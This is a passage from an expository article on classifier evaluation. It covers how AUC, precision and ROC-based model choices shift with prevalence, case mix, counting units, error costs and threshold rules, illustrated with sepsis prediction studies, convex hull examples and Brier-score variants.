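| Alerts per correct alert, 12-hour horizon | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

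In the last row, every score at or above the threshold is an alert, and an alert is correct if sepsis followed within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

Each system has its own threshold in this comparison, so the remaining differences in specificity come from the ROC curves. Michigan's false positive rate is about four times MetroHealth's at the same sensitivity. Its precision is also lower, although sepsis is more than twice as common there. With MetroHealth's false positive rate, Michigan's precision would be about 39% instead of 13%.

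Wong and colleagues suggest that the mix of cases explains much of the variation in AUC. Sepsis that begins outside hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that develops in patients already in hospital with other serious illnesses. At Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUC was highest, 72% and 60% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan and 44% in Oregon. The Michigan and Oregon sites are also referral centres that treat more complex patients.

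Four systems are too few to separate these explanations. Each system had also fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so the four curves come from four slightly different models. The results still differed after fine-tuning, but the study cannot show how the model would have done without it.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by testing a single locally trained version of the Epic model within one health system, on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUC was 0.89 overall, 0.92 among patients who went home from the emergency department, and 0.75 among those admitted from it.

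The overall AUC is much closer to the first of these, even though 4,328 of the 5,832 sepsis cases were in the second group. About 70% of the patients without sepsis had gone home from the emergency department, so the AUC mostly measures how well the model separates sick inpatients from people well enough to leave. A hospital that ran the same model only on patients admitted from the emergency department would get an AUC closer to 0.75.

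Dutta and colleagues also changed the definition of sepsis while keeping the patients and their scores the same. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model, 0.85 under a definition designed for public health surveillance, and 0.94 under one based on the rules for hospital quality reports. Changing the definition has the same effect as concept drift, since identical inputs now have different labels. Two hospitals that use different definitions could report different curves for the same model on similar patients.

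### Counting hospital stays or predictions

The AUC can also change when the population stays the same but researchers count something different. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested Epic's model, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.86 when the researchers counted each hospitalisation once and 0.62 when they counted individual predictions.

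To count by hospitalisation, Tuttle and colleagues used the patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay if the patient never developed sepsis. To count by prediction, they went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours.

At a threshold of 25, the model detected 62% of the hospitalisations with sepsis. Its precision was 14.5% when counted by hospitalisation, or about six false alerts for each true one, and about 4% when counted by prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

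Counting by hospitalisation makes the classifier look better than counting by hour, partly because it ignores a false alert on Monday if the patient develops sepsis on Thursday. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alert, since their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis. In the hourly count, long stays carry more weight because they contribute more predictions.

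Tuttle and colleagues argue that the count by hospitalisation is biased because researchers must know when sepsis began to choose which score to use. They acknowledge that the hourly count also depends on choices, such as the eight-hour horizon. A nurse who must respond to each alert will learn more from the hourly figures, while a team deciding which patients to put on a watch list may care more about the figures for whole stays.

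This choice can reverse a comparison between hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that Emory had a higher AUC than Oregon when they counted encounters (0.90 against 0.85), but a lower one when they counted predictions of sepsis at any later point in the stay (0.76 against 0.79).

### Whether the original AUC predicts later performance

An AUC that falls on new data may still help a developer choose between models, provided the models keep the same ranking. In Wong and colleagues' study, the second version of the Epic model outperformed the first at every threshold in all four systems, even though both versions' AUCs varied widely between systems. However, only the second version was fine-tuned locally, which gave it an advantage.

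Other researchers have compared larger groups of models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, ranked 44 chest X-ray models by their AUC on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then by their AUC on each of four outside collections. The NIH ranking had correlations of 0.86, 0.87 and 0.89 with three of the outside rankings but only 0.29 with the fourth.

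The fourth collection covers only pneumonia, whereas the original AUC was averaged over 14 findings. Mahbub and Biswas's own measure, designed to predict which models would generalise, did no better on this collection, with a correlation of 0.31. The correlation rose to 0.66 when they recalculated the measure for pneumonia alone. Much of the failure may therefore come from ranking the models on one task and using them for another.

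The high correlations may also make choosing a model look easier than it is. The 44 models ranged from fully trained networks to general-purpose image encoders with only a small classifier trained on top. Predicting that a strong model will beat a weak one is easier than ranking several good models, which is what most developers have to do.

Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, compared six models on the same pneumonia task in the original and new data. They ranked the models on each of three collections and tested them on a fourth, from Spain. With a small classifier trained on top of each model, the rank correlations were 1.00, 0.94 and 0.83. With six models, a correlation of 0.94 means that two adjacent models have swapped places, and 0.83 could mean that one model has moved two places.

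The ranking became less reliable when Larrea and colleagues measured the original AUC on fewer labelled images. The average correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when they used 50 images from the largest collection instead of 7,506. A small sample can therefore mislead a developer about which model ranks cases best and about where to put the threshold.

Model rankings seem to carry over less well to new data when they use a measure that depends on the models' final decisions. Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, trained 11 models to recognise abnormalities in images from a swallowed capsule camera. They ranked the models by macro-F1, which depends on the class a model chooses for each image. The ranking on the original data had a correlation of 0.70 with the ranking on one outside collection but only 0.19 with the ranking on another. The model that came first on the original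 data came first on one of these collections and fifth on the other. Some of this variation is noise, since the rankings on two parts of the original data had a correlation of only 0.57.

Hanson and Jha then trained 11 more versions on a different collection and reported both macro-F1 and AUC. The versions' macro-F1 rankings on the two test sets had a correlation of −0.21, while ranking the versions by the reported AUCs gives 0.65. Neither figure is precise, with only 11 versions of two model designs, but the contrast suggests that the models' ability to rank cases transferred between the test sets better than their decisions did.

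Two other studies found that F1 changed more than AUC on new data. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) tested models that recognise facial movements on five datasets, holding out each in turn. F1 changed significantly more than AUC for nearly all the movements. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve fell further and more often than AUC. It attributes this to the new data harming calibration and the detection of positives more than the ranking. Differences in prevalence could also have contributed, since the first two measures depend on it.

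A model can also have the higher AUC in every group of cases but the lower AUC when the groups are combined. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) show this with a constructed example in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* Suppose model A ranks cases perfectly within each of two hospitals but gives everyone at the second hospital a higher score than anyone at the first. Model B has an AUC of 0.80 both within and between hospitals. If the hospitals contribute equally and have the same prevalence, half of the positive–negative pairs come from the same hospital. Model A ranks all of these correctly but only half of the other pairs, so its overall AUC is 0.75, below model B's.

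Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for such reversals among 35 measures designed to detect when a language model's answer is wrong. In 239 pairs of measures, one had the higher AUC on all four sets of questions, but in 66 of these pairs it had the lower AUC on some mixture of the sets. All 66 reversals disappeared once the researchers rescaled each measure so that its scores had a similar distribution on every set. The count also depends on how they decided which answers were correct. Of 62 reversals found in one half of the data, only 13 also appeared in the other half under all three ways of marking the answers.

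The reversals were rarer in a test on images. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared four ways of detecting an image classifier's mistakes on photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. In 15 of 18 comparisons, one method won on all four broad types of damage and on every mixture of them. When they split the damage into 15 narrower types, one method won on every type in 14 comparisons. They confirmed that it also won on every mixture in 10 of these. In one other, it lost by at least 0.05 in AUC on some mixture, and the remaining three were unresolved.

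## Choosing a model before the conditions of use are known

A developer often has to choose a model without knowing the prevalence or error costs its users will face. The usual practice is to assume one set of conditions and keep the candidate with the lowest cost under them. Provost and Fawcett call this practice brittle, because that model may be a poor choice under the real conditions. One of their examples is fraud detection, where the amount of fraud changes monthly and error costs depend on staffing and reimbursement. Their convex hull method lets developers postpone the choice until the conditions are known.

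### Lines of equal cost

A higher true positive rate can make up for a higher false positive rate. By the formula for expected cost, two operating points cost the same if

(TPR₂ − TPR₁) / (FPR₂ − FPR₁) = c_FP(1 − π) / (c_FN π)

The right-hand side is the slope of the iso-performance lines, the lines of equal cost on the ROC plot. Lines closer to the top left corner have lower costs. At a slope of 5, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point lowers the cost only if the true positive rate rises by more than five points.

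Provost and Fawcett consider a population with five negatives for every positive. If both kinds of error cost the same, the slope is 5. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5. In their example, the best lines with these two slopes touch the ROC curves of different models.

An invented example with three classifiers shows how much this can matter. Each has a fixed threshold, and the population consists of 100 positives and 500 negatives. The costs are in units of one false alarm:

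| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Total cost, equal error costs | Total cost, a miss costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 50% | 5% | 75 | 1,275 |
| Classifier B | 65% | 20% | 135 | 975 |
| Classifier C | 95% | 35% | 180 | 300 |
| Flag nobody | 0% | 0% | 100 | 2,500 |
| Flag everybody | 100% | 100% | 500 | 500 |

A developer who assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad will choose A. If a miss turns out to be 25 times as bad as a false alarm, A's errors will do more than four times as much harm as C's, and flagging everybody would be better than using A.

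### Building the convex hull

B never has the lowest expected loss, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. Suppose a user tosses a coin for each case and follows A on heads and C on tails. This catches 72.5% of positives with a false positive rate of 20%. B has the same false positive rate but catches only 65%, so the coin toss has a lower expected loss than B whenever misses carry any loss. The coin toss's expected loss is the average of A's and C's, so at least one of them must also be lower than B's.

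The same argument rules out any classifier that lies below a straight line between two others. The points that survive are the corners of the ROC convex hull, which has the shape of a rubber band stretched over the top of all the points. A developer can build it as follows:

1. Plot each classifier's operating point. For a model that gives scores, plot a point for every threshold. Add the bottom left corner (flag nobody) and the top right corner (flag everybody).
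2. Start at the bottom left and draw a line to the point that gives the steepest slope. In the example this is A, with a slope of 10.
3. Repeat from the new point, looking only to the right, until the line reaches the top right. From A, the steepest line leads to C, with a slope of 1.5. From C, it leads to the corner, with a slope of 0.08.
4. Discard every point below these lines.

Each remaining point is the best choice when the slope is between the slopes of the two lines that meet there. A is therefore best between 1.5 and 10, and C between 0.08 and 1.5. Above 10 it is best to flag nobody, and below 0.08 to flag everybody. Once users know their prevalence and costs, they can calculate the slope and look up which classifier to use. Provost and Fawcett call the resulting system a hybrid. A model trained later can be discarded unless it extends the hull.

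Rough knowledge of the conditions may be enough to choose a model. Provost and Fawcett suppose that a false alarm costs between $10 and $20 and a miss between $200 and $250, again with five negatives per positive. The slope is then between 1/5 and 1/2. In their example, one model is best throughout this range, and only its threshold needs adjusting. If the slope can be anywhere from 1/5 to 3, three models are each best for part of the range.

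Tossing a coin to choose between A and C never beats both on expected cost, but it can help when users set a hard limit. If the false positive rate must not exceed 20%, C is not allowed, and the coin toss catches more positives than A or B. A weighted coin can reach any point on the line between A and C. For a false positive rate of 11%, the user follows C in 20% of cases and A in the rest, which catches 59% of positives. The drawback is that identical cases can get different answers, so a fraudster could resubmit a rejected claim to get another toss.

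### What the hull guarantees

Provost and Fawcett prove that for any prevalence and any error costs, the hybrid's expected cost is no higher than that of the best candidate. The comparison is only with the models the developer has, so a hybrid built from poor models may still be poor. The result extends to any measure that never gets worse when the true positive rate rises or the false positive rate falls, such as accuracy or precision. It also holds when a team can check only a fixed number of cases. The result can fail when users impose several limits at once, because two limits together may exclude the entire hull but allow a point below it.

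The proof assumes two classes and an equal cost for all errors of the same kind. In Elkan's example of a bank's card payments, that cost varies from payment to payment. Provost and Fawcett suggest handling such differences by weighting each case by its cost. The ROC curves must also hold in the population where people use the models, and they may not if the mix of cases changes.

The developer must also know the true and false positive rates accurately. The hull is made of the highest points among many estimates, so it tends to be too optimistic, as does the measured performance of a tuned threshold. Suppose ten equally good models each catch 80% of positives, and the developer tests each on its own sample of 100 positives. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 86% on average. Testing all the models on the same positives would usually reduce this bias, because the models would make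 many of the same errors. Provost and Fawcett recommend averaging ROC curves over several rounds of cross-validation, but an unbiased estimate of the finished hybrid's performance still requires fresh data.

### How often one model dominates

A hybrid is unnecessary if one model dominates the rest. Provost and Fawcett looked for dominant models in two earlier sets of experiments. One was Andrew Bradley's 1997 comparison of six learning algorithms on six medical datasets, in which no model dominated on any dataset. The other was their own work with Ron Kohavi on ten datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection for testing learning algorithms. Only one of those ten, Vehicle, had a dominant model.

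On the UCI dataset Road, naive Bayes was best at slopes below 0.38, and an average of many decision trees was best at higher slopes. On Satimage, another UCI dataset, the best model changed six times as the slope increased, and four models were each best over some range.

However, one small crossing is enough to rule out dominance, and chance differences in the test data can make two close curves cross. Provost and Fawcett acknowledge that the result was close on some of their datasets. The number of crossings also doesn't measure how much a user would lose by keeping a single model. Some models do dominate in practice, as the second version of Epic's sepsis model dominated the first. The experiments show that a developer should check for crossings before assuming that the best model under one set of conditions is also the best under others, but they don't show that most users need a hybrid.

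### When a known cutoff settles the choice

Provost and Fawcett use two models that rank 100 cases, half of them positive, to show why performance elsewhere on the curve is irrelevant to users with one fixed cutoff. One, which we can call Top, recognises 20 of the positives, puts them first and orders the rest at random. The other, Bottom, recognises 20 of the negatives, puts them last and orders the rest at random. A team works down the list from the top:

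| Cases checked | Positives found with Top | Positives found with Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| 80 | 42.5 | 50 |

Both models have an AUC of 0.70, so the AUC gives no reason to prefer either. A team that checks 20 cases should use Top, and one that checks 80 should use Bottom.

The model with the higher AUC can be the wrong choice. If Bottom learned to recognise 30 of the negatives instead of 20, its AUC would rise to 0.80, but its first 20 cases would still contain only about 14 positives. A team that checks 20 cases would find about six fewer positives if it switched to Bottom for its higher AUC. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) notes that early work on training models to maximise AUC found that this goal is generally inconsistent with minimising classification error.

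A team that always checks 20 of 100 cases would gain nothing from keeping two models, and each extra model needs testing and maintenance. A developer with few labelled cases can use all of those cases to compare models at the cutoff that will be used.

This argument depends on the cutoff staying where it is. A team that checks 40 of 100 cases should use Top. If only 60 similar cases arrive the next month and the team still checks 40, it will be checking two-thirds of the list, where Bottom is better. A team that checks 50 of 100 can do better than either ranking by using the hull. If it flips a coin each time to decide whether to check the first 20 cases from Top or the first 80 from Bottom, it checks 50 cases and finds 35 positives on average, instead of about 31.

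### Training a model for one cost

Developers can also aim at one threshold during training. A model learns by minimising a loss, and for models that estimate probabilities the loss is usually a proper scoring rule, which means that giving the true probability minimises the expected loss. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, build on a theorem that every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of losses for single thresholds:

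L(y, q) = ∫₀¹ L_c(y, q) ω(c) dc

Here y is the label, q is the model's probability, and L_c is the loss from the decision at a threshold of c, where a false alarm has a loss of c and a miss has a loss of 1 − c. The weight ω(c) is how much training emphasizes decisions at that threshold. Squared error weights all thresholds equally. Log loss, the most common choice, uses a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% gets about 25 times as much weight as one of 50%.

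*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that a loss with all its weight on the threshold users need cannot distinguish between two probabilities on the same side of that threshold. With a threshold of 30%, a positive case gets the same loss whether the model gives it a probability of 1% or 29%, so training gets no signal that 29% is closer to the right decision. Buja and colleagues instead concentrate the weight around the threshold and leave a little elsewhere, which they call tailoring.

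Tailoring helps a model that is too simple to get every probability right. Buja and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial example from Hand and Vinciotti. Each case is a point in a square, and its probability of being positive depends on its direction from one corner, rising from 0% along one side to 100% along the other. Cases with a probability of 30% therefore lie on a straight line from the corner at 27° to the first side, and those with a probability of 50% on a line at 45°.

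Logistic regression produces straight boundaries, but those for different thresholds are always parallel, so it cannot match both the true 30% line and the true 50% line. When the model was trained with log loss on 4,000 simulated cases, its 30% boundary ran roughly parallel to the true 50% line. With a loss tailored to 30%, that boundary came close to the true 30% line, but the tailored model's 50% boundary must then also run at about 27°, when it should run at 45°.

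A similar but weaker pattern appeared in real diabetes data from 724 people. The data were split at random 400 times, with ordinary logistic regression trained on half of the splits and a version tailored to a 90% threshold trained on the other half. The tailored version had clearly lower costs at a 95% threshold, a borderline advantage at 90% and slightly higher costs at 50%. All the splits reuse the same people, so the comparison cannot show how much the benefit would vary between groups of patients.

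### Why the conflict disappears for accurate probabilities

If a model can represent the true probability of every case, training for one threshold and training for many have the same solution, because the true probabilities minimise the expected loss under every proper scoring rule and give the best decision at every threshold. With unlimited data, it then makes no difference how the thresholds are weighted, as long as each gets some weight. Buja and colleagues regard log loss as the efficient choice for a model of the right form when data are limited, so tailoring the loss to particular thresholds can make the model's estimates less precise.

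Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, tested both situations with simulated data. Three groups of users had thresholds spread around 20%, 50% and 80%. Sharma trained logistic regressions on 1,500 cases with four different losses, one of which was designed to protect whichever group fared worst. The table shows the extra cost for the worst-off group, compared with perfect probabilities and multiplied by 1,000:

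| Training loss | Model of the right form | Model too simple |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.27 | 17.70 |
| Squared error | 0.32 | 16.97 |
| Weighted by the average of the users' thresholds | 0.32 | 16.96 |
| Designed for the worst-off group | 0.30 | 16.98 |

Log loss did best when the model had the right form, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. When the model was too simple, the other losses cut the extra cost by about 4% relative to log loss. Squared error, which uses no information about the users, did as well as the two losses designed for them, so the gain seems to come from giving less weight to extreme probabilities. Using the wrong form of model raised the extra cost about 66-fold under log loss, so a developer in this position would gain far more from improving the model than from changing the loss.

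### Recent experiments with neural networks

Modern neural networks are much more flexible than logistic regression, so tailoring should help them less. In some experiments, it has made them worse. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays for a user who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They built this ratio into the loss for some networks, and trained others with an ordinary loss and adjusted the probabilities for the ratio afterwards. The networks with ordinary training did better in all five runs and at every stage of training, even when both were judged by the weighted loss. A different kind of network gave the same result on a standard set of photographs.

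Autor and colleagues explain that a loss both guides how the network classifies and rewards it for learning to tell cases apart. Heavy weights guide classification correctly but weaken that reward. Suppose a network gives a group of patients a probability of 50%, and could learn to divide them into equal halves with risks of 30% and 70%. This would reduce ordinary log loss by 0.082 per patient, but with weights of 99 to 1, scaled to average 1, it would reduce the loss by only 0.003. This user would flag everyone with a risk above 1%, and so would treat both halves the same, but the features that distinguish them may also help the network recognise patients whose risk is below 1%.

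*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) compares ordinary training with methods that use costs that vary from case to case. Each of these methods did better than ordinary training on some real datasets and worse on others, and they clearly helped only on an artificial dataset. Ordinary training also has the practical advantage that users can adjust for costs afterwards. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) recommends doing this when costs are unknown during training or change later.

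Some of the effect of a cost-specific loss is equivalent to changing the threshold. Lieberman, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing for ROC Curves on Class-Imbalanced Data*, trained 512 copies of a network to tell cats from dogs, with 100 images of one for each image of the other. They varied only three settings of the loss, which adjust the balance between the classes. One setting alone explained 95% of the variation in the true positive rate at a fixed threshold. But the AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.74, and all three settings together explained only 11% of its variation. Most of the differences in how well the copies ranked images came from randomness in training.

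Lieberman and colleagues therefore trained a single network for many trade-offs. For each training image, they drew new loss settings at random and also gave those settings to the network as an input. This raised the AUC and made it less variable when one class was very rare.

Another option is to train directly for a high ROC curve in the region that users care about. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, did this with detectors of AI-generated text, then tested them on data from other sources. They compared ordinary training with a loss based on partial AUC, which counts only the part of the curve with few false positives and enough true positives. The table shows the partial AUC, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a new collection of student essays:

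| Model | Ordinary training | Partial AUC training |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-V3-large | 59.6 | 88.9 |
| ModernBERT-base | 27.3 | 49.6 |
| distilRoBERTa-base | 39.4 | 30.8 |
| TinyBERT | 16.4 | 19.2 |
| BERT-tiny | 5.2 | 6.3 |

All ten detectors had scored between 91 and 99 on the original data, which gave little indication of these differences. Training for partial AUC helped four of the five models on the new essays, but some of the gain could have come from extra training or rebalanced data rather than the loss itself. The four smaller models received partial AUC training in addition to ordinary training, and AI-generated text made up half of each batch.

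Thorat and Caines emphasise a more dramatic comparison, in which the detector with ordinary training wrongly flagged at least 91% of the human essays and the one trained for partial AUC flagged as few as 0.7%. The detectors also used different models, ModernBERT-base and the much larger DeBERTa-V3-large, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loss. Training for partial AUC also did not make thresholds carry over to new essays. When they set the better detector's threshold to flag 5% of the original human essays, it flagged 15.6% of the new ones.

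### Matching the choice to what is known

If the developer knows the cutoff, or the prevalence and both error costs, the best choice is the model with the lowest cost at that point on held-out data, regardless of the rest of its curve. For a flexible model, the evidence favours training with an ordinary loss and setting the threshold afterwards. A tailored loss is worth trying if the model must be simple and its probabilities are poor near the threshold.

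If the developer knows only a range of conditions, the corresponding range of slopes shows which models to consider. If one model is best throughout, the developer can choose it and leave the threshold adjustable. If different models are best in different parts of the range and only one can be deployed, the developer can compare how much worse than the best model each could be. In the example with classifiers A and C, suppose the prevalence is fixed and uncertainty about the cost of a miss allows any slope from 1/5 to 3. C's expected cost is at most 69% higher than that of the better classifier, while A's can be more than four times C's. C is therefore the safer choice, even though A is better over half of the range of slopes.

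If the range is wide but users will learn their conditions before they act, it makes sense to keep all the models on the hull. A single model with accurate probabilities is enough if its curve is close to the hull throughout.

If the developer must fix both the model and the threshold before the conditions are known, the hull is not enough to choose a model. The developer also has to decide how much weight to give each set of conditions, and different weights can favour different models.

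## What an average over thresholds measures

Summarizing performance across thresholds in a single number requires a weight for each set of conditions, even if the developer did not choose the weights, and a rule for setting the threshold under each condition. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues keep the weights fixed, change the rule, and find that several familiar measures are average losses under different rules.

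### Average loss under three threshold rules

They describe each operating condition by a cost proportion, c, which here means the false alarm's share of the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. The two costs sum to 2, so a false alarm costs 2c and a miss costs 2(1 − c). At c = 0.1, a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. Prevalence stays fixed, and c is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

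For users who never move the threshold, each false alarm and each miss costs 1 on average across all values of c, so the average loss is the error rate. Accuracy can therefore describe performance over a wide range of costs, but only for these users.

Other users read the scores as probabilities and set the threshold equal to c. If the model gives a positive case a probability of q, these users miss the case whenever c is above q. The average cost of that case is

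∫ from q to 1 of 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²

A negative case with probability q becomes a false alarm whenever c is at or below q, at an average cost of

∫ from 0 to q of 2c dc = q²

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative) over all cases. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that gives every case a probability of 50% scores 0.25.

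A third group uses only the ranking and flags a share of cases equal to the miss's share of the cost, m = 1 − c. At c = 0.1, these users flag the top 90% of cases. Their average loss is

π(1 − π)(1 − 2AUC) + 1/3

The formula follows from the loss at one value of m, which is 2mπ(1 − TPR) + 2(1 − m)(1 − π)FPR. The share flagged, πTPR + (1 − π)FPR, equals m, so the loss equals 2m(π − m) + 2(1 − π)FPR. The first term averages π − 2/3. For the second, flagging a random share of cases is the same as putting the threshold at the score of a random case. If that case is positive, the share of negatives scoring above it averages 1 − AUC. If it is negative, the share averages one half. The average false positive rate is therefore π(1 − AUC) + (1 − π)/2. Multiplying this by 2(1 − π) and adding π − 2/3 gives the formula.

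### Two models under each rule

At a prevalence of 50%, the formulas match the losses of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' models A (naive Bayes, with an AUC of 0.79) and B (a decision tree, with an AUC of 0.67):

| How users set the threshold | Measure of average loss | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | Error rate | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the cost proportion | Brier score | 0.328 | 0.231 |
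| Share flagged equals the miss's share of the cost | 1/3 + (1 − 2AUC)/4 | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| Best possible threshold for each cost | Loss on the convex hull | 0.095 | 0.209 |

(Their opening table gives B a Brier score of 0.24, which does not quite match the 0.231 in their table of losses.)

Model A has the better AUC and model B has the better Brier score. Each metric is appropriate for users who set their threshold by the rule on which it is based. A developer who can also tell users how to set the threshold should choose the model and the rule together. Among the first three rows, A with the ranking rule has the lowest loss.

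The last row assumes that users always find the best threshold, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call an optimistic limit, but it helps explain A's high Brier score. A could have had a loss as low as 0.095 with the same ranking, so most of its 0.328 comes from poor probabilities. For a perfectly calibrated model, the cost proportion is the best threshold, so the second and fourth rows would be equal.

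The average loss also depends on what users know about the costs. If they never learn the costs and flag a random share of cases, the average loss exceeds that under the ranking rule by 1/6 for any model. It would be 0.355 for A and 0.415 for B.

In the two-normal example, the ranking rule has an average loss of 0.12, only slightly above the 0.11 for calibrated probabilities with a threshold that follows the costs. Dividing the probabilities by 100 does not change the ranking rule's loss, so the rule is useful when the scores are unreliable as probabilities.

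The ranking rule can be very wasteful. With a perfect ranking and 50% prevalence, users should always flag half of the cases. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the rule flags 90% instead, so four-ninths of its flags are false alarms. At 1% prevalence, even a perfect ranking has an average loss of 0.323 under this rule, compared with 0.01 for flagging nobody. The formula still correctly describes what AUC measures, but few people who screen for a rare disease would set their threshold this way.

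### Hand's objection to AUC

In 2009, the statistician David Hand objected that AUC gives different weights to the same costs when it is applied to different models. Flores and colleagues state his result as a formula for calibrated scores:

AUC = 1 − (average of R(s)) / (2π(1 − π))

Here R(s) is the expected cost per case for a user with a cost proportion of s who sets the threshold at s, where the costs of the two errors add up to 1. The average runs over the scores the model gives to the population. If the model gives many cases a probability of 2%, the average therefore puts a lot of weight on users who think a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

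The two-normal example shows how much the weights can differ. With equal numbers of positives and negatives and calibrated scores, the table gives the share of AUC's weight that falls on moderate costs, where neither error is more than nine times as bad as the other:

| Mean of the positives | AUC | Weight on moderate costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 7% |

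The better model gives most cases a probability close to 0 or 1, so its AUC mainly reflects its performance for users who consider one kind of error much worse than the other. Two hospitals that compare these models by AUC in effect judge the harm of a missed cancer differently, even though the patients and the treatment are the same in every row.

Hand proposed a replacement, the H-measure, which uses the same weights for every model. According to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, it is a rescaled average of the loss at the best possible threshold, with each cost proportion c weighted by 6c(1 − c). This weighting puts about 94% of the weight on moderate costs for all three models in the table.

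They reply that Hand's objection depends on the threshold rule. He assumed that users choose the best threshold for each cost. If users instead flag a share of cases that matches the costs, AUC gives the average loss when every cost proportion is equally likely. This weighting is the same for every model.

Both results are correct, but the reply helps only people who follow the ranking rule. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC for a related situation, in which a team can act on a limited number of cases but does not yet know how many, such as an intensive care unit with an uncertain number of free beds. Even there, AUC may weight the wrong part of the list. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* gives the example of a clinic with ten doses of penicillin. The clinic will treat only the first few people on the list, whereas AUC counts every possible cut-off.

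### AUC as average accuracy over prevalences

The same paper gives another interpretation of AUC, based on label shift. Suppose a model is calibrated on a population with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and both kinds of error cost the same. If prevalence changes to 1 − t, the best threshold on the original probabilities is t. Now pick a case at random from the balanced population, let t be its score, work out the accuracy at that prevalence and threshold, and repeat. The average accuracy equals the AUC. (The theorem as printed has an extra factor of one half, which must be a slip, because a perfect model has an AUC of 1 and is 100% accurate at every prevalence.)

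This is some reason to treat AUC as a measure of performance under changing prevalence, but the model's own scores again determine how much weight each prevalence gets. In the two-normal example, the AUC of 0.92 puts 48% of its weight on prevalences below 10% or above 90%. If the positives have a mean of 4, that share is 93%. Someone who expects prevalence to stay between 5% and 20% has no way to include that knowledge in the AUC.

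The average also describes a calibrated version of the model, which may not be the version in use. In Flores and colleagues' intensive care example, AUC was higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, even though predictions for African American patients were less accurate at equal death rates. This happened because the model was poorly calibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. In the full dataset, the model performed about equally well for both groups, so the example shows that AUC can fail to reflect poor calibration but is not evidence that this model is unfair.

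### Averages over a stated range

Flores and colleagues propose that developers state the range of conditions they expect and average only over that range. For prevalence, they suggest giving equal weight to equal steps in log odds, because the prevalence of a disease can differ by orders of magnitude between populations. If prevalence could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, this puts about half of the weight below 1 in 1,000, compared with only 9% if equal steps in prevalence itself had equal weight. A developer must choose a scale as well as a range, and the choice of scale can matter a great deal when the range is wide.

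For uncertain costs, Flores and colleagues derive a bounded version of the Brier score. Let a and b be the lowest and highest plausible cost proportions, and let clip(z) move any value below a up to a and any value above b down to b. If users set the threshold equal to their cost proportion, and all values between a and b are equally likely, the average loss is

[mean of (y − clip(q))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (b − a)

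where y is the outcome and q the model's probability. The costs of the two errors again add up to 2. The second mean is what perfect predictions would score after clipping, so subtracting it gives a perfect model a loss of 0. With a = 0 and b = 1, the formula gives the ordinary Brier score.

They tested this on a decision about tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer but has side effects. Guidelines disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before she takes it, with recommended thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. The researchers compared two logistic regressions and two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees:

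| Model | AUC | Brier score | Bounded Brier score, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without breast density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost modified for a 2% threshold | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |

The modified model has by far the worst Brier score, but its loss is 18% lower than the others' over the range of thresholds that doctors debate. That range has 1.3% of the weight in the ordinary Brier score. Choosing by AUC would have favoured the second model, which does no better than the others within the range. According to Flores and colleagues, the modified model stays ahead if the range's bounds move moderately, but falls behind as the range widens towards 0 to 100%.

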